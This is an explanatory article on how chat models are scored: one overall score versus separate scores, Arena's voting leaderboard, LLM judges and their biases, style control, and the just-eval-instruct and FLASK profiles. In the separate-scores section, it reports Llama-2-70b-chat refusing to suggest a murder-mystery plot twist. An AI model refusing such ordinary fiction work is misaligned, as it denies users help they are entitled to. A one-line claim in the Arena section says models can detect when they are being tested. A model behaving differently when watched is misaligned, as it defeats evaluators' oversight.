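# One overall score or many separate scores for chat model quality

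## How chat models are scored

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer users' messages in conversation. People choosing between chat models and developers checking whether a new version improves on the last both want to measure how good the answers are. Most conversation has no answer key that a program could use to mark replies, as it could with a multiple-choice test. Many different replies to a request for a cover letter would do, and some are better than others. Evaluators therefore collect judgements of quality and turn them into scores. Some publish an overall score, which is one number per model, while others publish a profile, which is a set of separate scores for different qualities or kinds of task.

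There is no standard way to score chat models. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge. However, most chat model evaluations have the same parts.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluator gives every model the same set of prompts, which are questions or instructions. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads the models' responses. A scoring rule specifies the form of the judge's verdict, such as a whole number from 1 to 10 or a choice between two responses. The rule may include a rubric, a written description of what a response must do to earn each score. The evaluator then combines the verdicts, which may number in the thousands, into the few numbers that readers see.

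Somebody has to decide each of these things, and a different decision can change the scores while the models stay exactly the same.

### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

To rate a response, a judge reads it and gives it a number on a fixed scale. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie.

Rating models takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs. Twenty models need twenty ratings per prompt, but they form 190 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. In practice, evaluators compare only a sample of the pairs or set every model against one fixed opponent. However, judges may use a rating scale differently, so the same answer could get a 7 from one and a 5 from another. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, gave this as their reason for choosing comparisons,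 since their website, now called Arena, takes votes from the general public, who can't be held to one rubric. Judges also tend to bunch their ratings. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, found that their human raters drifted towards the middle of a five-point scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models' ratings of academic papers fell mostly at 6 and 7.

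*Who can we trust?* (2026) sums up earlier research as finding that when language models act as judges, their comparisons are more stable than their ratings and closer to human opinion. But the advantage may be smaller than it looks. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* tested both methods against human scores and found that ratings ordered the papers about as well as comparisons did. The ratings were in the wrong place on the scale, and once the test adjusted for that, the advantage of comparing disappeared. This result may not carry over from academic papers to chat, but it suggests that ratings are often enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which model is ahead.

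Comparison also doesn't measure how good a response is in absolute terms, so a terrible response can still win against another terrible one. Arena gives voters a "both are bad" button as well as a tie button, but a win over a bad response counts the same as a win over a good one.

### From votes to scores

Ratings can simply be averaged, but votes take more work. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that counting the share of comparisons each model wins is not enough, because it ignores the strength of the opponents. A model that happened to face weak opponents scores too high.

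The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It gives every model a score, s, and assumes that the chance of model i beating model j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the chance is one half. If model i is ahead by 1, exp(−1) is 0.368, and the chance is 1/1.368, or 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88%. In practice the evaluator has the votes and wants the scores, so a computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. As *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) points out, this is an ordinary logistic regression, which any statistics package can do.

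Leaderboards often convert the scores to the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Dividing a gap on this scale by 400 and multiplying by 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10) gives the gap to use in the formula. If two models are rated 1,500 and 1,400, the gap of 100 becomes 0.576, exp(−0.576) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64. The higher-rated model should therefore win about 64 of every 100 comparisons that have a winner. With a 20-point gap, it should win about 53, an advantage that a user would find hard to notice.

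The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero and measure the rest from there. A score therefore shows where a model stands relative to the others on the list, not whether any of them is good. The formula also puts all the models on a single line. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time. It can't represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although *Who can we trust?* notes that the verdicts of language models do contain such circles. It also can't represent a model that wins on coding prompts and loses on medical ones. Such a model gets a score somewhere in between, which depends on how many prompts of each kind the voters sent.

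An evaluator can fit the formula several times, once for each quality or each kind of prompt, and publish the results side by side. *HUMAINE* (2025), which describes a large survey on the research platform Prolific, does this with a version of the formula that allows for ties. This version adds a number for how readily people call a tie on a given quality. If that number is 1, two equally good models tie a third of the time. Ties become rarer as the gap between the models widens. A tie counts as half a win in the final score.

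### People and language models as judges

Most evaluators treat human judgement as the standard, but people are slow and expensive, and they get tired. Ye and colleagues noticed this particularly when people were checking code. Since 2023, language models have done much of the scoring. The evaluator writes a prompt with the user's question, one or two responses and instructions, and the judge model returns a short explanation and a verdict.

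Much of this practice is based on an experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In it, 58 people, mostly graduate students, and several language models compared the responses of six chat models. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

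That figure excludes ties, which removes many of the hard cases. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. Researchers still use these numbers for comparison. *MindTailor* (2026) sets them beside the agreement among three newer judge models, which gave identical verdicts in 66% to 76% of cases, or 82% to 91% without ties.

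Zheng and colleagues also tested the judges for faults. They showed the judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. The verdicts changed mostly because the judges favoured whichever answer came first. The researchers also padded 23 answers by repeating the items of a list in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%. On basic maths problems, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve such problems when asked separately. When it was given a reference answer to mark against, this fell to 3.

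All of those models are long obsolete, but research from 2026 still reports order effects and sensitivity to the choice of rating scale. A simple defence against order effects is to ask the judge twice, with the responses swapped the second time, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the problem is less serious than it looks, because judges contradict themselves mainly on pairs that are close in quality, and a mistake there does little damage to a ranking of many models. Such mistakes matter more to someone choosing between the top two.

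The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, advises evaluators to check automated scores against human ones on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). The result is often a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means they do so perfectly, and 0 means there is no such relation. Ye and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate the same responses to 200 prompts and found a correlation of 0.73. When they removed the reference answer from GPT-4's instructions, the correlation fell to 0.57.

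### MT-Bench

The same 2023 paper introduced MT-Bench, and many later tests follow its pattern. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling information out of a text), reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. In one question, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 rates the response to each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the mean of its 160 ratings. In 2023 GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, scored 2.61.

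Later tests kept the same basic method but changed parts of it. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, which uses 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users and has the judge compare each response with one from a fixed baseline model. In just-eval-instruct, the judge still rates responses but gives each one several ratings.

That last change addresses a weakness that Zheng and colleagues acknowledged. They instruct the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and return a single number. They don't specify how it should weigh accuracy against creativity, and the score barely reflects safety.

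### Axes and slices

The term "multi-dimensional evaluation" has two meanings. In one, the judge scores the same response on several qualities, called axes, such as factuality, safety, helpfulness or depth. In the other, the evaluator divides the prompts into groups, called slices, such as coding prompts and medical prompts, and scores each slice separately. A score on one axis or one slice is a subscore.

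MT-Bench divides its prompts into eight slices but doesn't score responses on separate axes. The slices are informative. In the 2023 results, the open model Vicuna-13B won 47% of its comparisons on science questions and GPT-3.5 won 53%, but on maths they won 18% and 64%, though each figure is based on only ten questions. Slicing results takes little work, because anyone with the individual verdicts and a label for each prompt can sort them afterwards, even years later. Evaluators have to ask for separate axis scores at the time of judging, because if a judge gave a response only an overall 6 out of 10, sorting can't show how many of the lost points were due to factual errors.

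In an invented example, two models answer the same coding prompts and an equal number of medical prompts. A judge rates every response from 1 to 10, once for factuality and once for depth.

| Model and prompts | Factuality | Depth | Both axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, coding | 9 | 7 | 8.0 |
| Model A, medical | 8 | 4 | 6.0 |
| **Model A, all prompts** | **8.5** | **5.5** | **7.0** |
| Model B, coding | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
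| Model B, medical | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| **Model B, all prompts** | **6.5** | **7.5** | **7.0** |

Both models score 7.0 overall. In the axis profile (the first two figures in each bold row), Model A leads on factuality (8.5 to 6.5) and Model B leads on depth (7.5 to 5.5). In the slice profile (the last column), Model A leads on coding (8.0 to 6.5) and Model B leads on medical prompts (7.5 to 6.0). All of these scores come from the same set of ratings.

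Suppose a clinic wants a model for medical questions. The slice profile would lead it to pick Model B, which scores higher on medical prompts only because its answers go deeper. Model A is more factual on those prompts, 8 to 7. A slice score averages over the axes and an axis score averages over the slices, so the clinic needs the individual cells of the table, which neither profile contains.

FLASK uses both kinds of breakdown. Ye and colleagues gathered 1,740 prompts and had a language model label each with a subject, a difficulty level and the three most relevant of twelve skills, which include factuality, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The judge rates each response from 1 to 5 on only those three skills, and the ratings can then be averaged by skill, subject or difficulty. A model's factuality and harmlessness scores therefore come largely from different prompts, so the axes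 in FLASK are partly slices as well.

The 7.0 in the invented table is a composite, an overall score calculated from subscores by a stated rule, in this case a plain mean. An overall score can also be holistic, meaning that the judge gives one verdict on the whole response, as in MT-Bench. The two kinds of score can disagree. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), the full study behind the Prolific survey, collected both judgements on separate axes and a holistic one. Each participant talked to two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns, then chose a winner or a tie on each of four axes: task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety. Participants then answered a separate question about the overall winner. Because the overall verdict is not calculated from the other four, a participant could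 prefer one model on three of the four axes and still choose the other overall.

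## The case for one overall score

The main argument for an overall score is that it reflects how much each quality matters to users. Someone who prefers one model on three of four axes but picks the other overall has shown how much the fourth matters to them, which the separate verdicts don't reveal. A buyer usually ends up with one model and a developer ships one version, so somebody has to weigh accuracy against warmth and brevity. If an evaluator publishes only separate scores, every reader has to make up their own weights. Asking users which response they would rather have gets the weights from the people who will use the model, without anyone having to write them down.

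A single score also makes it easy to compare quality with price. Arena (2026) plots each model's rating against the median cost of a task. On 22 November 2026 it had enough cost data for 112 models, and only ten offered the best rating available at their price. A buyer who trusts the rating could ignore the other 102. With a dozen quality scores, few models would be ruled out this way, because another model would have to be at least as good on all twelve scores and no more expensive.

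Pooling all the prompts also reduces noise. Evaluators report noise as a confidence interval, a range around each score. They usually use a 95% interval, which means that if they repeated the evaluation 100 times, about 95 of the intervals should contain the true score. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the leading model on French prompts in December 2025 had a rating of 1,518, plus or minus 33, from 377 votes, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 23rd. Narrowing that to plus or minus 3 would take about 46,000 votes for this one model, when the French leaderboard had 51,497 votes for all 176 models together. Pooling reduces only random error, though. If French speakers prefer a different model from other users, the pooled score won't show it, however many votes it includes.

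One public score is also easier to check and harder to cherry-pick. Arena has published the code behind its rankings, so anyone can run it on the fraction of votes that Arena releases. A company with twenty subscores can advertise the three on which it wins, but it has less to choose from when there is one agreed score.

### Arena

Arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also choose two models to compare by name, but those votes don't count towards the leaderboard, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

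Arena discards some votes before calculating scores. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes one filter that removes votes on prompts meant to make a model reveal its identity (less than 4% of votes) and another that thins out the most frequently repeated prompts (about 10%). Since September 2025 the site has also dropped votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. It then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes, giving less weight to the most common kinds of battle so that heavily tested models don't dominate the result. Finally, it puts the scores on the chess scale and adds 1,000, a change that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls "purely cosmetic".

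Arena uses the confidence interval around each rating to work out the best and worst rank a model could have. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end. Suppose model A scores 1,500 ± 10, model B 1,490 ± 10, and model C 1,470 ± 5. The intervals of A and B overlap, so each could be first or second. C's interval ends at 1,475, below both of the others, so C is third.

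The main text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 had 9.2 million votes and 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520, and the fifteenth model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, had 1,493. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the leader should win 51% of its decided comparisons with the second model, 55% with the fifteenth, and 78% with IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, which had 1,305 points. The rating is therefore much more useful to a buyer for ruling out weak models than for choosing among the leaders. Among the leaders, price varies far more than quality. A typical task cost 5 cents with Gemini 4 Carbon and 46 cents with Claude Fable 5.1, which came ninth.

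Arena's leaderboard is free to read, and the company earns its money from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of Arena users' votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, although the chief executive acknowledged that it depends on usage and isn't recurring. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January and $3.1 billion in October. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) describes the paid product as diagnostics for areas such as maths and coding, so Arena's own customers, at least, want more than one number.

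Those customers include companies whose models Arena ranks, a conflict that TechCrunch highlights in the title of *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena presents itself as a neutral third party. It argues in its October funding announcement that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, and that somebody independent has to check how AI behaves in real use. The Chinese technology site IT之家 quotes the announcement in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

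### Scores built from tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines test results into an overall score called the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5 of the index, from October 2026, which combines nine tests in four categories. Each category counts for a quarter of the total.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Questions or tasks | Weight |
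|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces files for long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across simulated office apps | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks on a command line | 66 | 10% |
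| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Completes scientific tasks on a command line | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves problems with exact answers | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 10% |

Most of the tests give a percentage, which goes straight into the weighted mean. In AutomationBench-AA, a model gets nothing for a task if it breaks one of the task's rules. AA-Omniscience contributes two figures. The share of correct answers counts for 10% of the index, and a score for not making up answers when the model doesn't know counts for 5%.

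AA-Briefcase is itself a composite score. Judge models mark each file against a pass-or-fail rubric and also compare pairs of files, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. The company combines these results into a chess-style rating, subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25 and, at a weight of 15%, adds 3.75 points to an index that runs from 0 to 100. Another 100 rating points would add 0.75 points to the index.

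Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the scores, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on the general tests. The mean of these is 26.05, and the published total was 26.0. Small differences like this come from rounding and from the company freezing a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index.

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index has limitations and may not suit every use, but is confident that it is "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any ...". The argument that users set the weights doesn't apply here, because the company sets them. Forty science problems count for twice as much as 657 office workflows, and a buyer with other priorities might rank the models differently. The index also covers work more than conversation, and none of its nine tests measures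 whether people enjoyed talking to the model.

The contents of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index change often. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that version 4.0 dropped three tests that AI companies liked to cite in their marketing. Versions 4.1, 4.2 and 5 followed in June, September and October 2026. These updates keep the score useful as models improve, but scores from different versions can't be compared. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for making meaningful tests at the frontier. If so, choosing the tests for a composite score is harder than raising a model's score on them.

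A weighted mean requires every model to take the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this requirement by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. The method resembles Bradley-Terry with benchmarks in place of opponents. A model gets more credit for a good result on a hard benchmark, and two models can appear on the same scale even if they took different tests. The index comes with 90% confidence intervals. A personal site, aidanvyas's *LLM Benchmark Results*, uses these intervals when it combines the index with three other scores. It gives the index a weight of up to 30%, which shrinks as a model's interval widens. If the interval is a fifth as wide as the whole spread of scores, the weight falls to 24%.

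### Correcting for style

Users don't always weigh the qualities of an answer in ways they would defend. They may vote for a long answer with headings and bullet points over a short one that is more accurate. An evaluator could ask for separate verdicts on accuracy and presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran Arena, instead kept the single vote and estimated how much of it was due to style.

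The method, called style control, adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, as before. The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. Each coefficient g measures how strongly voters respond to the corresponding difference. The leaderboard fits the scores and coefficients together but shows only the scores, which estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

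Each difference is measured relative to the total:

z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

where f is, for example, the length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 20/1,020, or 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 20/60, or 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens both times, but a reader would only notice the second. LMSYS then normalises these values so that the coefficients can be compared. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, lists 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019, so length mattered about eight times as much as the next feature.

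Several models moved a long way when LMSYS applied all four controls. The ranks below are from August 2024 and include ties.

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

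The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, ranked as high as they did largely because of their style. Claude 3 Opus ranked lower because of its style, mostly its plain formatting. Controlling for length alone moved it from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th.

LMSYS acknowledged the main weakness of this method, which is that it analyzes existing votes instead of running an experiment. A longer answer may win because it is longer, or because it contains reasoning that makes it better. The regression can't fully separate the two, so style control may take away credit that a model deserves. Style control is also somewhat at odds with the original argument for a holistic score. If users are the right people to weigh the qualities, it isn't obvious why an evaluator should overrule them about headings. The usual answer would be that users want good information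 and formatting distracts them from it. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about what ought to count, and LMSYS says that what counts as a distorting factor is partly a matter of interpretation.

AlpacaEval had already made a similar correction. In this automatic test, a language model compares each response with one from a baseline model. The original score was the share of comparisons won, which a model could raise by writing more. The length-controlled version, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a regression with a length term to estimate what the win rate would have been if the answers were equally long. LMSYS gives the term as tanh(d/σ), where d is the difference in length and σ is the standard deviation of such differences, a measure of their typical size. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and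 three give 0.995, so lengthening an answer that is already much longer than the other hardly changes the correction. Unlike in Arena's formula, 20 extra tokens count the same whether the other answer has 20 tokens or 500.

Arena still uses style control and has since added other corrections. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that people voting in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to correct for each bias. But a correction that works in one setting may not work in another. In August 2025 the site went back to the plain formula for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

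### Llama 4 and private testing

Style control doesn't stop a company from choosing which model to have rated. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised second place on the leaderboard for one of them, Maverick. The version that earned that place was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it updated its own rules. It then tested the public version, which came 32nd. By November 2026 that version was 260th.

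Later the same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that the problem went well beyond Meta. It examined 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before Llama 4's release. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard.

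Picking the best of many results inflates a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions and each rating has a confidence interval of plus or minus 10 points. By luck alone, the highest rating will on average be about 10 points above the true value. In November 2026, ten extra points would have lifted Claude Fable 5.2 from eighth place to a tie for third.

The researchers also objected to how Arena distributed its battles, since every battle gives a company data on what voters ask and like. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. To test the effect of such data, they trained a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. They took this as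 a sign that companies can fit their models to the leaderboard without making them better in general. But Arena-Hard takes its prompts from the same users, so this result alone doesn't show whether the model also became more useful elsewhere.

The paper proposed five changes, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company's rules as of April 2026, adopts some of them. The researchers had found that 205 models had left the leaderboard without notice, while the official list of retired models had only 47. Arena now publishes a list of every model it retires from battles, but it has not adopted the proposal to retire equal shares of open and closed models. It says it usually samples public models evenly, with extra battles for new and leading ones. It has set no fixed limit on private testing, which it says is open to all developers as far as its systems allow. It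 still sends the private results only to the developer, who can withdraw a model before the test is finished. Arena argues that companies try out many versions privately anyway, and that testing them on the site gives the public a say in which one is released.

Two other rules deal with the Llama 4 problem more directly. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. A score from private testing is also labeled "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. These new votes correct for luck, because they played no part in choosing the winner, but they can't correct for a version that is better only at pleasing Arena's voters.

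Uneven testing can also make rankings inaccurate. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only if every model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, worked better with uneven numbers. Arena kept Bradley-Terry and in July 2025 changed how it weights battles to offset the imbalance, which widened confidence intervals and produced more ties.

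Most of these criticisms would also apply to a profile of separate scores. A company that can test 27 versions in private can also pick the one with the best factuality score, and unequal access to data would distort twelve scores as easily as one. The exception is the paper's warning about relying on a single leaderboard. If everyone watches the same number, developers have a strong reason to train for whatever raises it, including things users don't value. Separate scores would at least make it easier to notice if a model had improved in style but become less accurate.

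## The case for separate scores for factuality, safety, helpfulness and depth

The main argument for scoring each quality separately is that a developer can't tell from a low overall score what needs fixing. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, add that overall verdicts are hard to check. A judge may prefer a response because it is longer or more polite, and nobody reading the verdict would know.

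Two responses in their paper illustrate the problem. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered no when asked whether Facebook had changed its company name, although the company had become Meta in 2021. Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery and proposed organising a scavenger hunt instead. GPT-4 rated both responses from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

| Response | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Mean |
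|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about Facebook | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Refusal to discuss a murder mystery | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |

Both responses average 2.4, but the first model needs to be more accurate, while the second needs to stop treating fiction as dangerous. More safety training would probably make the second problem worse. A developer could find this out by reading the two responses, but separate scores are much quicker when there are a thousand.

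Unlike Arena's relative ratings, a score on a fixed scale, such as 4.3 out of 5 for factuality, also shows how far the judge thinks a model is from perfect.

### just-eval-instruct

Lin and colleagues compared ways of turning a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. Developers usually train the model on example answers, and often also on people's preferences between answers. The researchers' own method, URIAL, leaves the model unchanged and puts a few carefully written examples before the user's question. They put together a test called just-eval-instruct to see what each method improved.

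The test has 1,000 prompts. Of these, 800 are ordinary requests: 420 from AlpacaEval, 300 from a project called LIMA and 80 from MT-Bench. The other 200 are malicious or provocative requests, which test whether a model avoids harmful answers. The evaluation works as follows:

1. The model answers every prompt, always picking the likeliest next token so that other researchers can reproduce the result.
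2. GPT-4 reads the answers to the 800 ordinary requests and rates each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. It gives all five ratings in one reply, with a short reason before each.
3. ChatGPT rates the answers to the other 200 requests on safety alone.
4. The researchers average the ratings on each axis, then average the six axis scores with equal weights.

Helpfulness is how well a response addresses the request, factuality is whether its information is accurate, depth is how thorough and detailed the response is, and engagement is how natural and human it sounds.

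To check the judge, annotators read a sample of GPT-4's explanations and approved 94.1% of them. Annotators also compared pairs of responses, and their choices agreed with the judge's 87.8% of the time. These are good results, but they leave gaps. Approving a plausible explanation is easier than arriving at the same score independently. The pairwise check asked only which response was better overall, or whether the two were the same, so it doesn't show whether the depth score measures depth. Annotators also chose "same" for 71% of pairs in one match-up and 75% in another. If the judge called ties equally often, the two would agree on more than half of all pairs by chance.

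Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-7b-chat, both built on Llama-2-7b, illustrate what an average score can hide. Vicuna-7b learned from example answers, while Meta trained Llama-2-7b-chat on both example answers and human preferences.

| Axis | Vicuna-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.43 | 4.10 | −0.33 |
| Clarity | 4.85 | 4.83 | −0.02 |
| Factuality | 4.33 | 4.26 | −0.07 |
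| Depth | 4.04 | 3.91 | −0.13 |
| Engagement | 4.51 | 4.70 | +0.19 |
| Safety | 4.60 | 5.00 | +0.40 |
| **Average** | **4.46** | **4.47** | **+0.01** |

Llama's average is slightly higher than Vicuna's, but a slightly different weighting would put Vicuna first. The separate scores are much more useful because they show that Llama is behind on four of the six axes, including all those about the content of ordinary answers, and that a perfect safety score and a livelier tone raise its average. A company opening a chatbot to the public might well choose Llama. Vicuna is the better choice for someone who wants help with research and doesn't plan to ask for anything harmful.

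Increasing the number of example answers in URIAL from three to eight raised the Llama-2-7b base model's average score from 4.33 to 4.37. But only safety improved, from 4.29 to 4.97, while the other five scores fell. Lin and colleagues recommend three examples for their balance and lower cost, even though eight gave the higher average.

The scores in the test's profiles are harder to compare than they look, because the safety score comes from different prompts and a different judge than the others. Llama's 5.00 for safety shows that ChatGPT rated its answers to malicious requests harmless, not that GPT-4 rated its ordinary answers safer than Vicuna's. The average treats a 5 from ChatGPT on one set of prompts as equal to a 5 from GPT-4 on another, though there is no particular reason to think they are equal.

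Clarity scores do little to separate the models. All seven tuned models got nearly full marks, between 4.83 and 4.99, while their helpfulness scores ranged from 4.10 to 4.90. Clarity therefore adds about the same amount to every model's total.

GPT-4 also had to rate qualities that didn't apply. It gave the murder mystery refusal a 3 for factuality because the response contained no facts, but gave another model's list of invented plot twists a 5, even though it noted that this list contained no facts either. Because it gave all five ratings together, its general impression of a response may have influenced each of them.

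### Matching the qualities to the prompt

FLASK, which came out the same year, avoids rating plot twists for factuality because it scores only the skills that matter most for each prompt. Ye and colleagues sort the twelve skills into four groups:

| Group | Skills |
|---|---|
| Logical thinking | Correctness, robustness, efficiency |
| Background knowledge | Factuality, common sense |
| Problem handling | Comprehension, insightfulness, completeness, metacognition (awareness of one's own limits) |
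| User alignment | Conciseness, readability, harmlessness |

When people checked GPT-4's choice of skills for a sample of 200 prompts, they accepted about 95% of its choices.

The results show how a profile can guide a developer. At the time, many open models were trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers. Vicuna and a similar model, WizardLM, came close to GPT-3.5 on readability, conciseness and metacognition, but remained far behind on logic and factual knowledge. Ye and colleagues also compared four sizes of another open model, Tülu, and found that logical correctness improved quickly with size, while metacognition hardly improved beyond the smallest model, which had 7 billion parameters. A developer who wants better reasoning might therefore pay for a larger model, but one who wants more readable answers probably shouldn't. A profile can also guide buyers, and Ye and colleagues suggest that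 a small open model may be enough for casual conversation.

They also argue that separate scores are more accurate. They compared GPT-4's scores with those of human raters using rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of scores rather than their exact values. The correlation was 0.641 when GPT-4 gave each response one overall rating and 0.680 when it rated each skill separately. Rating skills separately also raised the correlation for two weaker judges, from 0.360 to 0.424 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.352 to 0.432 for Claude.

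However, this comparison favours the separate ratings. The human scores were for individual skills, so the researchers used each overall rating as the score for every skill in that response. If a person gave a response 5 for readability and 2 for factuality, no single number could match both. So some of the improvement would appear even if GPT-4 judged no better when rating skills separately. The result shows that separate ratings capture differences within a response that an overall rating misses, but not that they rank the models more accurately. GPT-4's written explanations also mattered about as much as the separate skills, since the correlation fell to 0.634 without the explanations.

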